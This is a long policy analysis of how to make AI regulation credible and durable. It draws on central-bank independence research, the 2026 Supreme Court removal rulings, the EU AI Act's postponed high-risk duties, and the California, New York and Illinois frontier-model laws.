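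The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or blocks a lab that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. It does not present evidence that either has happened. But outsiders would struggle to detect such a decision, and a blocked lab would not know whether the reason was safety or politics. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation is also worried. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration does not seem to know what a company must do to win approval.

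### Compliance without commitment

Since June, labs have given the government earlier notice, launched models when officials asked them to and mostly kept quiet. Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them. An adviser who works with major labs said companies were "walking on eggshells". The labs seem to be obeying particular officials, and their compliance could weaken when those officials leave or the threat fades.

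The companies described these arrangements as temporary. OpenAI said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", and called its cooperation a short-term step towards a repeatable process. Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group representing several leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". Labs do not usually ask for regulation, so these requests suggest they would accept a fixed burden in exchange for knowing what it is. Formal rules would also serve the companies' interests, since they would protect against sudden shutdowns and could be harder for small rivals to meet.

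Khan also saw growing market pressure. In late June he said the government's actions had almost completely stopped new releases and would soon hurt companies' profits. Meanwhile, Chinese labs kept releasing models that anyone could download. An informal system that delays American labs gives them more and more reason to test its limits, for example by calling a new model a minor update that does not need review.

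The June episode may also have made companies less willing to report problems. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that if cooperation leads to recalls, companies may cooperate less. Suppose a lab finds a flaw in its own model and wants to avoid a shutdown. If it stays quiet, there is a 50% chance that officials hear about the flaw from someone else, and a 60% chance that they then shut the model down, so the overall risk of a shutdown is 30%. The lab will report the flaw only if it thinks reporting carries a lower risk, which it has to guess because there is no published standard.

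The chance that officials learn of a flaw from someone other than the lab may also have fallen. Amazon's report led to the removal of a model that Amazon sold to its own cloud customers, so the next partner to find a flaw may tell only the lab. If that lowers the chance to 20%, a lab that stays quiet faces a 12% risk of a shutdown, and the government must be much gentler with labs that come forward. A published promise not to recall models over minor, promptly reported flaws would be an easy way to do this, if labs believed it.

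Some of the new cooperation will probably last anyway. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) is. The score would reflect how much new ability the technique gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The companies would want such a scale even if the government lost interest, because it helps them decide which flaws to fix first. Early access, staff time and computing power for government testers are less likely to last, because labs offered or expanded them under threat, and no law requires labs to continue or officials to honour any commitments made in return. Several bills in Congress would replace this system with a statutory one.

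## Delegation to an independent body

A government that expects to be tempted to reverse a policy can delegate the decision to someone who will be less tempted. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) shows that society can benefit from appointing a central banker who is more averse to inflation than society is. Only a handful of countries had a truly independent central bank at the time, but most do now, as Rogoff recalls in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021).

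An independent body for AI would decide on chip licences or model releases, and the president could not fire its members for decisions he dislikes. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court made such a body almost impossible at the federal level, so the practical question is how much of the benefit other arrangements can provide.

### A delegate who minds more than the public

In the inflation model, a government with a = 1 and k = 2 ended up with inflation of 2 and a loss of 8. Suppose it appoints a central banker whose a is 4. If people expect inflation of e, she will choose inflation of (e + 2)/5. People who know this expect 0.5, and she chooses 0.5. Society, whose a is still 1, loses 4 because output is 2 below what it wants and 0.25 because of inflation. The total loss of 4.25 is nearly as low as under a perfectly kept rule.

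To make a low-inflation policy credible, a central banker only has to care more about inflation than the ministers who appointed her, and they have to be unable to overrule her. She need not be wiser or more honest than they are.

The drawback appears when something unexpected happens after people have set their wages. If an oil crisis would cut output by 5 points, a government with an a of 1 would accept 2.5 points more inflation so that output falls by only 2.5 points. The banker would accept 1 point more inflation, and output would fall by 4 points. The table gives society's average loss without shocks, with moderate shocks (a standard deviation of 2 points of output) and with large shocks (5 points).

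| Who decides | Average inflation | No shocks | Moderate shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government, a = 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20.5 |
| Delegate with a = 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Delegate with a = 4 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 7 | 21.25 |
| Nobody: a fixed rule of zero inflation | 0 | 4 | 8 | 29 |
| Delegate with a = 1 who does not want extra output | 0 | 4 | 6 | 16.5 |

When shocks are large, the delegate with a = 4 does worse than the government would have done alone, and one who puts somewhat less weight on inflation does better than either. Rogoff showed more generally that the ideal delegate puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

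The delegate in the bottom row, whose k is zero, does best at every size of shock. She dislikes inflation exactly as much as society does but does not try to push output above its normal level. Alan Blinder, a vice-chair of the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, argued that real central bankers can simply behave this way.

For an AI regulator, setting k to zero means ignoring the race with rival countries. Giving the regulator a mandate that leaves out the race matters more than choosing a regulator who is exceptionally cautious about AI. Surprises in AI are large and frequent, and an exceptionally cautious regulator would respond too little to evidence that a rule was pointless. The Commerce Department, which houses both BIS and CAISI, is an awkward place for such a body because promoting American business is part of the department's job.

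When Rogoff submitted his paper, referees objected that the government could undo a central bank's independence whenever it liked. He thought the time and effort needed to do so might be protection enough. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) opens with a children's story about the same problem. Frog puts cookies in a box, ties it with string and sets it on a high shelf to stop himself and Toad from eating them, but Toad keeps pointing out that they can still get at the cookies.

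### What independence did for inflation

The early evidence was encouraging. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen OECD countries and found that politically controlled central banks tended to produce higher and more variable inflation, with little visible effect on growth or unemployment. This fits the model, in which discretion brings inflation without extra output. Growth was also no steadier under political control, so the cost that Rogoff predicted did not appear.

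Cukierman and colleagues scored central bank laws in 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on sixteen points, such as the governor's term, who could dismiss the governor, and how much the bank could lend to the government. More legal independence went with lower inflation in the 21 industrial countries but made no measurable difference in the 51 developing countries. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua scored above the median for independence but had some of the worst inflation in the sample. How often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation in developing countries. High inflation also led to faster turnover later, so causation ran in both directions.

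In the industrial countries, the whole result came from the limits on lending to the government, a detail that matters for anyone designing an AI regulator. The rules on appointing and dismissing governors, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives did not contribute significantly. A likely reason is that outsiders can check a lending limit, while a governor's independence is a matter of judgment.

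Later research made the link between central bank independence and low inflation look weaker. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies and found publication bias, but also a genuine effect. Kokoszczyński and Mackiewicz-Łyziak (2023), in *Central bank independence and inflation*, see no stable general pattern in the literature, even among similar countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports the criticism that indices of independence capture the proximate reason for low inflation but miss the ultimate one. The economist Adam Posen argued that a financial industry that opposes inflation can produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. If so, a country that copied the law but lacked such an industry would gain little.

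Politicians can also get around the law by choosing who runs the central bank. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They used biographies, press coverage and a survey of 262 economists to rate each governor's independence. Appointments did not become less political as the laws improved. Where central banks could set monetary policy themselves, reforms meant to shield governors from politics were associated with more political appointments. Governments that lost control of monetary policy apparently tried to regain it through their choice of governor.

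Inflation was 0.46 percentage points lower under central bank governors who were one standard deviation more independent, although this may be because governments make more political appointments when inflation is already high. It is harder to explain in that way why government bonds rose when a country announced a more independent governor. The drift towards political appointments was weaker in countries that were joining the EU or borrowing from the IMF, which suggests that an outside party that can withhold something a government wants can protect an institution better than the institution's own statute.

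### Trustees and telephone companies

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the argument to regulation. He distinguishes an agent, who saves the government time and should follow its wishes, from a trustee, who is useful because she is not bound by them. A testing office that reports to the Commerce Secretary is an agent, so it can help the government write a better-informed safety rule but cannot make the government's promise to keep that rule more credible.

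Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller examined what makes regulators credible in a 1994 comparison of telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They concluded that private companies invest when the law limits the regulator's discretion, when those limits are hard to change, and when courts will enforce them. A commission that is independent on paper is not enough. In the 1960s, Jamaica replaced its telephone company's licence with oversight by a commission of the North American type. Disputes over prices followed, investment suffered, and the government took over the company in 1975. Private owners returned in the late 1980s under a licence that guaranteed a rate of return, which they could enforce in court with a final appeal in London.

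The guarantee made the promise believable but weakened the company's incentive to cut costs. Britain had stronger institutions, so it could use a more flexible system of price caps. Levy and Spiller's finding suggests that a country without a trusted regulator has to write more rigid rules, which is a serious handicap in a field that changes as fast as AI.

### Slaughter and Cook

The United States had used independent commissions for more than a century. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court removed their main legal protection.

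President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without accusing her of misconduct. The statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officers who use it must answer to the president, who can dismiss them at will.

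The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) classifies issuing rules that bind private parties, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power. A regulator that licensed chips or blocked model releases would almost certainly be exercising that power. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) counts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies now exposed to at-will removal of their members, and advises companies to plan for less continuity between administrations.

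On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to keep the protection for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. The majority held that he first had to give her notice and a chance to respond, and that the cause had to be substantial and not a pretext for finding a "more congenial" replacement. It did not decide whether he could eventually remove her. It justified the exception by pointing to the founders, who had shielded the First Bank of the United States from presidential control.

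A footnote in *Cook* makes giving AI oversight to the Federal Reserve a bad way for Congress to use this exception. Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, a law firm's summary, reads the footnote as a prohibition on new powers remote from monetary policy. The wording is softer than that, since the justices "do not suggest" that Congress could add such powers, which leaves the question open but invites a challenge. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* notes that the footnote does not explain how remote is too remote. It also warns that if removal protection did not cover the Fed's regulatory work, a president could cite a regulatory dispute to remove a governor over interest rates. Giving the Fed AI licensing could therefore weaken the Fed without protecting the licensing work.

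A separate AI commission would have an even weaker case for protecting its members from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Supreme Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers other agencies, and AI regulation has no obvious one.

The status of an agency's staff is less clear. Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, thinks the only defensible reading is that the ruling covers agency heads. But Chief Justice Roberts used the general term "subordinates", which the administration can cite to claim power over career employees too. Bednar cites surveys in which the share of federal employees who felt able to report lawbreaking without retaliation fell from 72% in 2024 to 22.5%. If testers at an AI agency had the same fear, the best of them could leave even if no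 one was fired.

### What Congress can still do

Congress can still require an agency to follow certain procedures. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorums, which set how many members must be present, and supermajority votes, which would usually give a member of the minority party a veto. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees.

The protection a supermajority requirement gives depends on how the statute words it. Suppose a five-seat AI commission needs four votes to loosen a safety rule, and the president fires the two members who object. If the statute requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the remaining three members cannot loosen the rule until the Senate confirms someone else. If it requires four-fifths of the members in office, those three can loosen it immediately.

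A president can also fire enough members to leave the commission without a quorum. If labs need approval before release, this blocks every new model, and the industry will press the president to fill the seats. If labs may release a model unless the commission objects, every model gets through. Requiring approval therefore makes the commission harder to sabotage, but new releases then depend on the president and the Senate to keep it running.

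Congress would find it harder to take power back from a president than to grant it. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, expects presidents to veto bills that reduce their regulatory power, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The pending federal bills would put the new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, and every later president would inherit any power they create, including one who wanted to abandon the rules. Congress should therefore write the procedural limits into the first statute rather than count on adding them later.

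Congress can also put risk measurement outside the president's control. According to Bednar, the *Slaughter* majority accepts removal limits for bodies without executive power, and gives as examples Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts, both of which Congress chartered. By that logic, Congress could charter a testing institute with its own directors and endowment, as long as its findings were not binding. GAO, Congress's audit agency, is another possible home for this work. Its head serves a fifteen-year term, and the president cannot remove him. He can audit federal agencies, though the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that he may not execute the laws.

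### Substitutes beyond the president's reach

An agency with its own source of funding is harder to weaken through budget cuts. The *Cook* majority cited the Fed's freedom from congressional budgets as a mark of its independence. Congress set up similar funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, drawn from the Fed's earnings. In 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request its next payment, and Congress cut the ceiling on its funding by almost half. Dedicated funding protects an agency from a hostile legislature for a while, but not from a director who wants the agency to do less.

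Federal judges hold office for life, and courts can make officials follow a statute. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law of judicial review, so a company challenging a chip rule usually needs a constitutional argument or a claim that BIS exceeded its powers. Courts can also overturn their own precedents. *Humphrey's Executor* lasted 91 years, and Congress built dozens of agencies on it. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the justices did not say whether those agencies' past actions remain valid.

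The *Slaughter* ruling does not limit how states organise their own governments. California's constitution lets the governor appoint public utilities commissioners but requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature to remove them. The state could set up an AI commission the same way. For now the state's attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, enforces SB 53. Congress could override state AI laws with a single statute, and a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. A state cannot run export controls, so it could do little about chips sold abroad.

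The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. An American president cannot fire the office's staff, but the office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission also wants Europe to catch up in AI, so its k is well above zero. The Commission can reorganise the office or tell it to enforce the rules less strictly against a company, and the Parliament and member governments can amend the act. A lab could also keep a model out of Europe, or Washington could threaten tariffs.

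Licensed private auditors could do the testing, and Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. The president cannot dismiss a private auditor, but the authority that issues licences can withdraw them or lower its standards. An auditor who depends on the lab for fees may also be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks found that 59% did. When the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

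Several weak substitutes can together be enough to make a lab prepare. In the earlier example, a lab prepared for a testing rule only if it thought the rule had at least a 71% chance of surviving. Suppose a federal rule and a state rule require the same tests, and each has a 60% chance of surviving. If they survive or fail independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one survives, so the lab prepares. The true figure is lower because one act of Congress could end both. Adding an EU rule helps more than adding another state rule, since Congress cannot repeal European law. This fails if the rules require different tests, because preparing for one then doesn't prepare the lab for another.

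### Accountability, capture and the missing target

The *Slaughter* majority argued mainly from democratic accountability. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* quotes a passage in which officials are accountable to the president and the president to the people. The argument has some force for AI. How much danger a country should accept to stay ahead of a rival is a political question, and a regulator told to ignore the race would overrule voters who care about it. Rogoff's model implies that those voters gain nothing from discretion, because everyone foresees its use. But this objection is weaker for AI than for inflation, since a waiver that everyone expects still saves labs time.

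It would be reasonable to let an independent body measure the danger and leave policy decisions to elected officials, who would have to publish their reasons when they depart from its findings. The next president could still reverse the policy, but would have to do so openly.

Industry capture is a more practical worry. Most of the people best able to test frontier models work for the labs or could get jobs there. An agency that the president cannot control also has fewer political allies, and may come to rely on the companies it regulates for information, staff and support. Ioannidou and colleagues expect central banks to face more lobbying as their powers grow. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a regulator could reduce this risk by assigning testers without asking the lab, paying them from a common fund and repeating a sample of their tests.

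The hardest problem is again that AI has no equivalent of the inflation rate. Parliaments can leave central banks alone partly because anyone can use that rate to judge whether the banks are doing their job. The result on lending limits suggests giving the agency duties that outsiders can check, such as examining a model for a set number of days before release, running the listed tests and publishing the results. These checks would show only that the agency had done its work, and labs may learn to pass the listed tests without becoming safer.

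### Where delegation would help

Compute rules rest on better measurements, since outsiders can count chips and BIS already measures processing performance. But an independent body would do little to make these rules last. Deciding who may receive American chips is an executive power tied to foreign policy, presidents bargain with the rules, and neither a state nor the EU can take over US export licensing. At most, delegation could provide an independent count of licences, shipments and diverted chips, which GAO or a chartered laboratory could publish every quarter. This count would not have saved the Affiliates Rule, which officials openly traded for rare earths, but it would expose less visible reversals, such as weaker enforcement during trade talks.

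Delegation could do more for model-access rules. Testing a model is technical work that a chartered institute, licensed auditors, a state and the EU can all do, and one decision in Washington cannot free a lab that sells worldwide from all of them. The president will keep the power to stop a dangerous release within hours, as in June 2026. An outside testing body could have determined within days whether Fable 5's flaw gave attackers anything new. That finding would have made it harder to prolong the shutdown if it was unjustified, and easier to defend it otherwise.

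## Statutes and constitutional limits

A president can now fire the members of almost any federal commission but still cannot repeal the laws they enforce. A statute makes lawmakers' commitments credible because several bodies must agree to change it, courts can order officials to obey it, and people who come to depend on it will defend it.

### Who has to agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy a veto player. In *Veto Players* (2002), he shows that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players rises and their views move further apart. Changing a US federal statute normally requires the agreement of three veto players, the House, the Senate and the president.

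Suppose a statute requires 60 days of outside testing before a lab releases a model. The president wants 20 days, the House 40 and the Senate 70. The requirement cannot change, because the Senate blocks any cut and the president and the House block any increase. If an election then produces a Senate that wants 50, all three want a shorter period. But the new Senate would rather keep 60 days than accept fewer than 40, so the president still cannot get 20. If the requirement were in an agency rule, the president could order a cut to 20 without Congress.

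This also protects bad laws and makes any law hard to pass. Congress has never passed a statute on testing frontier models.

### Lending to the king

The classic case of a government that limited its own power to break promises is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had forced their subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying his bankers. After Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and kings lost the power to dismiss judges at will. A king who wanted to default now had to persuade a Parliament made up largely of the kind of people who lent to him.

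Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the constitutional limits placed on the English Crown after 1688 led lenders to supply far more money, and eventually at much lower interest rates. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% on a long-term loan in 1693, 8% on the loan that founded the Bank of England in 1694, 5% in 1721 and 3% in 1731.

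Later historians doubted that 1688 caused the fall. Gregory Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, used land prices and rents to estimate private returns and found no change after the revolution. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, rose in wartime, and moved with Dutch rates. David Stasavage, in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), attributed lenders' trust to party politics. Many of the government's creditors were Whigs, and lenders were more confident when the Whigs controlled Parliament.

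North and Weingast may still be right that the new constitution made cheap borrowing possible, but lenders offered low rates only after a generation and under a friendly majority. AI companies decide how much to spend on compliance within months, so a new AI statute cannot rely on trust that builds so slowly. It needs a group that wants to keep it. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) found the same in modern America. Airline deregulation lasted because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it. The 1986 tax reform left behind no organised group with a stake in protecting it, and Congress gradually reopened the loopholes it had closed.

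### How the EU postponed its own law

The European Union's AI Act has been the largest test so far of whether an AI statute holds. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Companies have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and let humans override the system. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later.

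On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a delay. The Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of national governments adopted it on June 29. The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline, and moved the two dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

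Seven months is quick for the EU, so the veto players did not protect the date, but they did limit what changed. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once it decided that enough compliance tools were ready, or by the new dates at the latest. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that this gave companies a "moving target". The Parliament and Council agreed on fixed dates instead, hoping for greater predictability, a Parliament spokesperson told Pinsent Masons (*Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*, 2026). According to the law firm Cooley, they also refused to let companies stop registering systems that the companies themselves judge exempt. They added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people, which took effect on December 2, 2026.

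The official defence of the delay is that the tools for compliance did not exist. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification published by the EU for this purpose, can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to work out what the law requires and hope the authorities agree. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delay, adds that member states were late in setting up their national authorities. Industry groups had asked for more time for the same reasons, and DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) warned of a "compliance cliff".

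All of that is true, but none of it is evidence that the systems are less dangerous than legislators thought in 2024. The government postponed the rule because it and the standards bodies had not done the work required of them. Critics also suspected other motives. The Greens and the Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated that 69% of the Commission's 2025 meetings were with business and 16% with NGOs. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that the Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical.

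A date that depends on missing standards also creates a bad incentive, since many of the experts who write standards work for companies that will have to follow them. There is no sign that they were slow on purpose, but they had little reason to hurry. The same problem could return. By October 2026, fourteen months before the new deadline, the standards bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management. The amendment urges the Commission to have the rest ready in time, but only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding. Raposo, a law professor, concludes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels has only given itself more time.

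### The companies that had prepared

The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The EU offered no compensation to companies that had already spent the money.

The act also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Postponing the duties therefore enlarged the exemption. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, as saying that hiring software first sold before December 2, 2027 may stay outside the rules indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, pointed out that this encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most duties. It also puts companies that redesigned their hiring tools in 2025 to comply at a disadvantage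 against competitors that may never have to.

Preparing to comply still has some commercial value. Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, argues that corporate customers will keep asking suppliers for evidence of compliance whatever the deadline. He founded a company and writes for compliance professionals, so he is hardly neutral, but large buyers do often ask for more than the law requires.

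The independent laboratories that would test high-risk products had the most to gain from the original timetable. Kloepfel Consulting's *Implement AI Act swiftly* (2026) reports that their German association, TÜV-Verband, called for swift implementation and warned against weakening the act. The association's entry in the German lobbying register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836* (2026), shows that it also lobbied in Berlin for faster approval of testing bodies. But the duties had not begun, so the laboratories had little business to lose and much less influence than the telecoms and software companies that opposed the timetable.

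The amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models, which are the part of the act that covers frontier labs. These duties had applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on schedule in August 2026. CCIA, a big technology lobby group, had complained that the amendment did not raise the "outdated" compute threshold above which the strictest of these duties apply, Euronews reported. Missing standards could not justify a delay here, because the Commission had published a code of practice that labs could follow. Labs had also already done much of the work needed to comply. This is only one case, but it suggests that legislators should bring a duty into force early, even in a simple form, and refine it later.

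### Three state laws

In the United States, only states have enacted binding statutes on frontier models. California enacted the first. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, then signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Besides requiring the safety frameworks and incident reports described earlier, it protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

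New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

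These laws became milder before they took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. It also replaced the definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large, and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company $1.5 billion. A lab might well prefer paying New York's fine to complying, so the state laws rely mostly on the embarrassment of a public case.

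The amendment did help durability in one way. A lab can now reuse much of its California safety framework in New York, so a repeal in one state would waste less of the lab's money.

### Washington against the states

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Governors and legislators of both parties had objected to the ban, an example of how a federal system gives state laws defenders in Washington.

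President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His December 2025 order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York enacted its law anyway. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The obvious argument is that one state may not burden commerce in all the others. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including those raised in other states.

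A free speech challenge may be a bigger threat to SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech, because those provisions probably forced the companies to speak on controversial subjects. SB 53 requires reports on tests and safeguards, which are closer to ordinary safety information. But a lab could still make the same argument in court, which would be far easier than persuading the legislature to repeal the law.

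The main pending federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place. A later Congress could still give them up in exchange for a weak national standard, and a company planning for 2030 should allow for that possibility.

### A law nobody enforced

Both houses of Congress passed the 2024 law on TikTok's ownership by large majorities, President Biden signed it, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on January 17, 2025. The law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by January 19 or lose access to app stores and web hosting in the United States. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well under way.

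On January 20, 2025, with no sale under way, President Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law banning TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The pause was for 75 days, and he renewed it four times. Although the law was in force, TikTok kept operating openly for a year, until a new joint venture, in which ByteDance holds just under 20%, took over the American business in January 2026.

Courts could do little about the pause in enforcement. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and under *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, judges presume they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Users and app stores were happy with the pause, and members of Congress who objected had no standing to sue.

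Yet the penalties did have some effect. The law set a fine of up to $5,000 for each user, and with about 170 million American users, an app store could in theory have owed $850 billion. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for almost four weeks after the president's order, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face liability. An unenforced statute therefore still worries a cautious company, as the unenforced Diffusion Rule did, but only until an official gives it a written assurance.

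SB 53 and the RAISE Act each rely mainly on one attorney general for enforcement. An attorney general who campaigned on attracting AI companies could decline to bring cases.

### Drafting against repeal and neglect

Legislators can word a law to make it harder to abandon. Labs keep preparing for longer if penalties survive repeal, as the earlier calculation showed. Federal law already makes this the default, because a general statute preserves penalties that companies have already incurred unless the repealing law expressly cancels them. Legislators who want to forgive the penalties therefore have to defend that choice separately in public. The statute does not stop an official from declining to collect them.

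A private right to sue lets people enforce a law even when officials do not. Illinois and Texas have similar laws on collecting fingerprints and face scans. Illinois has let individuals sue since 2008, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, and the first case came in 2022, more than a decade after the law. But very large private claims give an industry a reason to attack the whole law. When Illinois's highest court allowed damages for every scan, one restaurant chain estimated that it could owe $17 billion, and in 2024 the legislature reduced the damages.

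AI laws have mostly avoided private rights to sue. SB 53 lets only whistleblowers sue, and the version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 let no private person sue, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025 and has not planned a successor, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes. Deciding who would sue is difficult, because a lab that skips a safety test may harm no identifiable person until something goes badly wrong, and federal courts require a concrete injury.

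A competitor that paid for the test does have one, because it lost money or time to the lab that didn't. Giving compliant labs the right to sue would let the companies that prepared enforce the rule. In the earlier example, if the regulator caught half of the labs that ignored a testing rule, a lab would prepare only if it put the rule's chances of survival above 83%. If rivals caught 40% of the labs the regulator missed, the threshold would fall to 78%. The right to sue would help more under an attorney general who had stopped enforcing the rule, because the rivals' cases would continue. Labs might misuse the right to harass each other, so the law should limit it to duties that a court can check easily, such as running a test and publishing the result.

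Grandfathering exempts whatever existed before a rule, which protects people who relied on the old law. The EU's version shows the danger of exempting products by launch date. Frontier labs replace their models every few months, so they would gain less from such an exemption than makers of hiring software. Legislators could instead protect companies that prepare early, the companies that the EU's delay penalised. For example, a lab that met the published standard before the deadline could count as compliant for three years even if the standard changed, unless a serious incident showed that its safeguards had failed.

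Veto players normally make a law hard to repeal, but a sunset date, on which the law expires unless legislators renew it, lets any one of them end it by doing nothing. Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994 for ten years and let the ban lapse in 2004. The old export control statute expired in 2001, and presidents kept the controls running under emergency powers until Congress passed a new one in 2018. Sunsets do help cautious legislatures agree to pass a law, and they force a review of the evidence. But few labs would build a costly testing facility two years before the law requiring it might expire. A scheduled review also forces a look at the evidence, but the law continues unless legislators change it.

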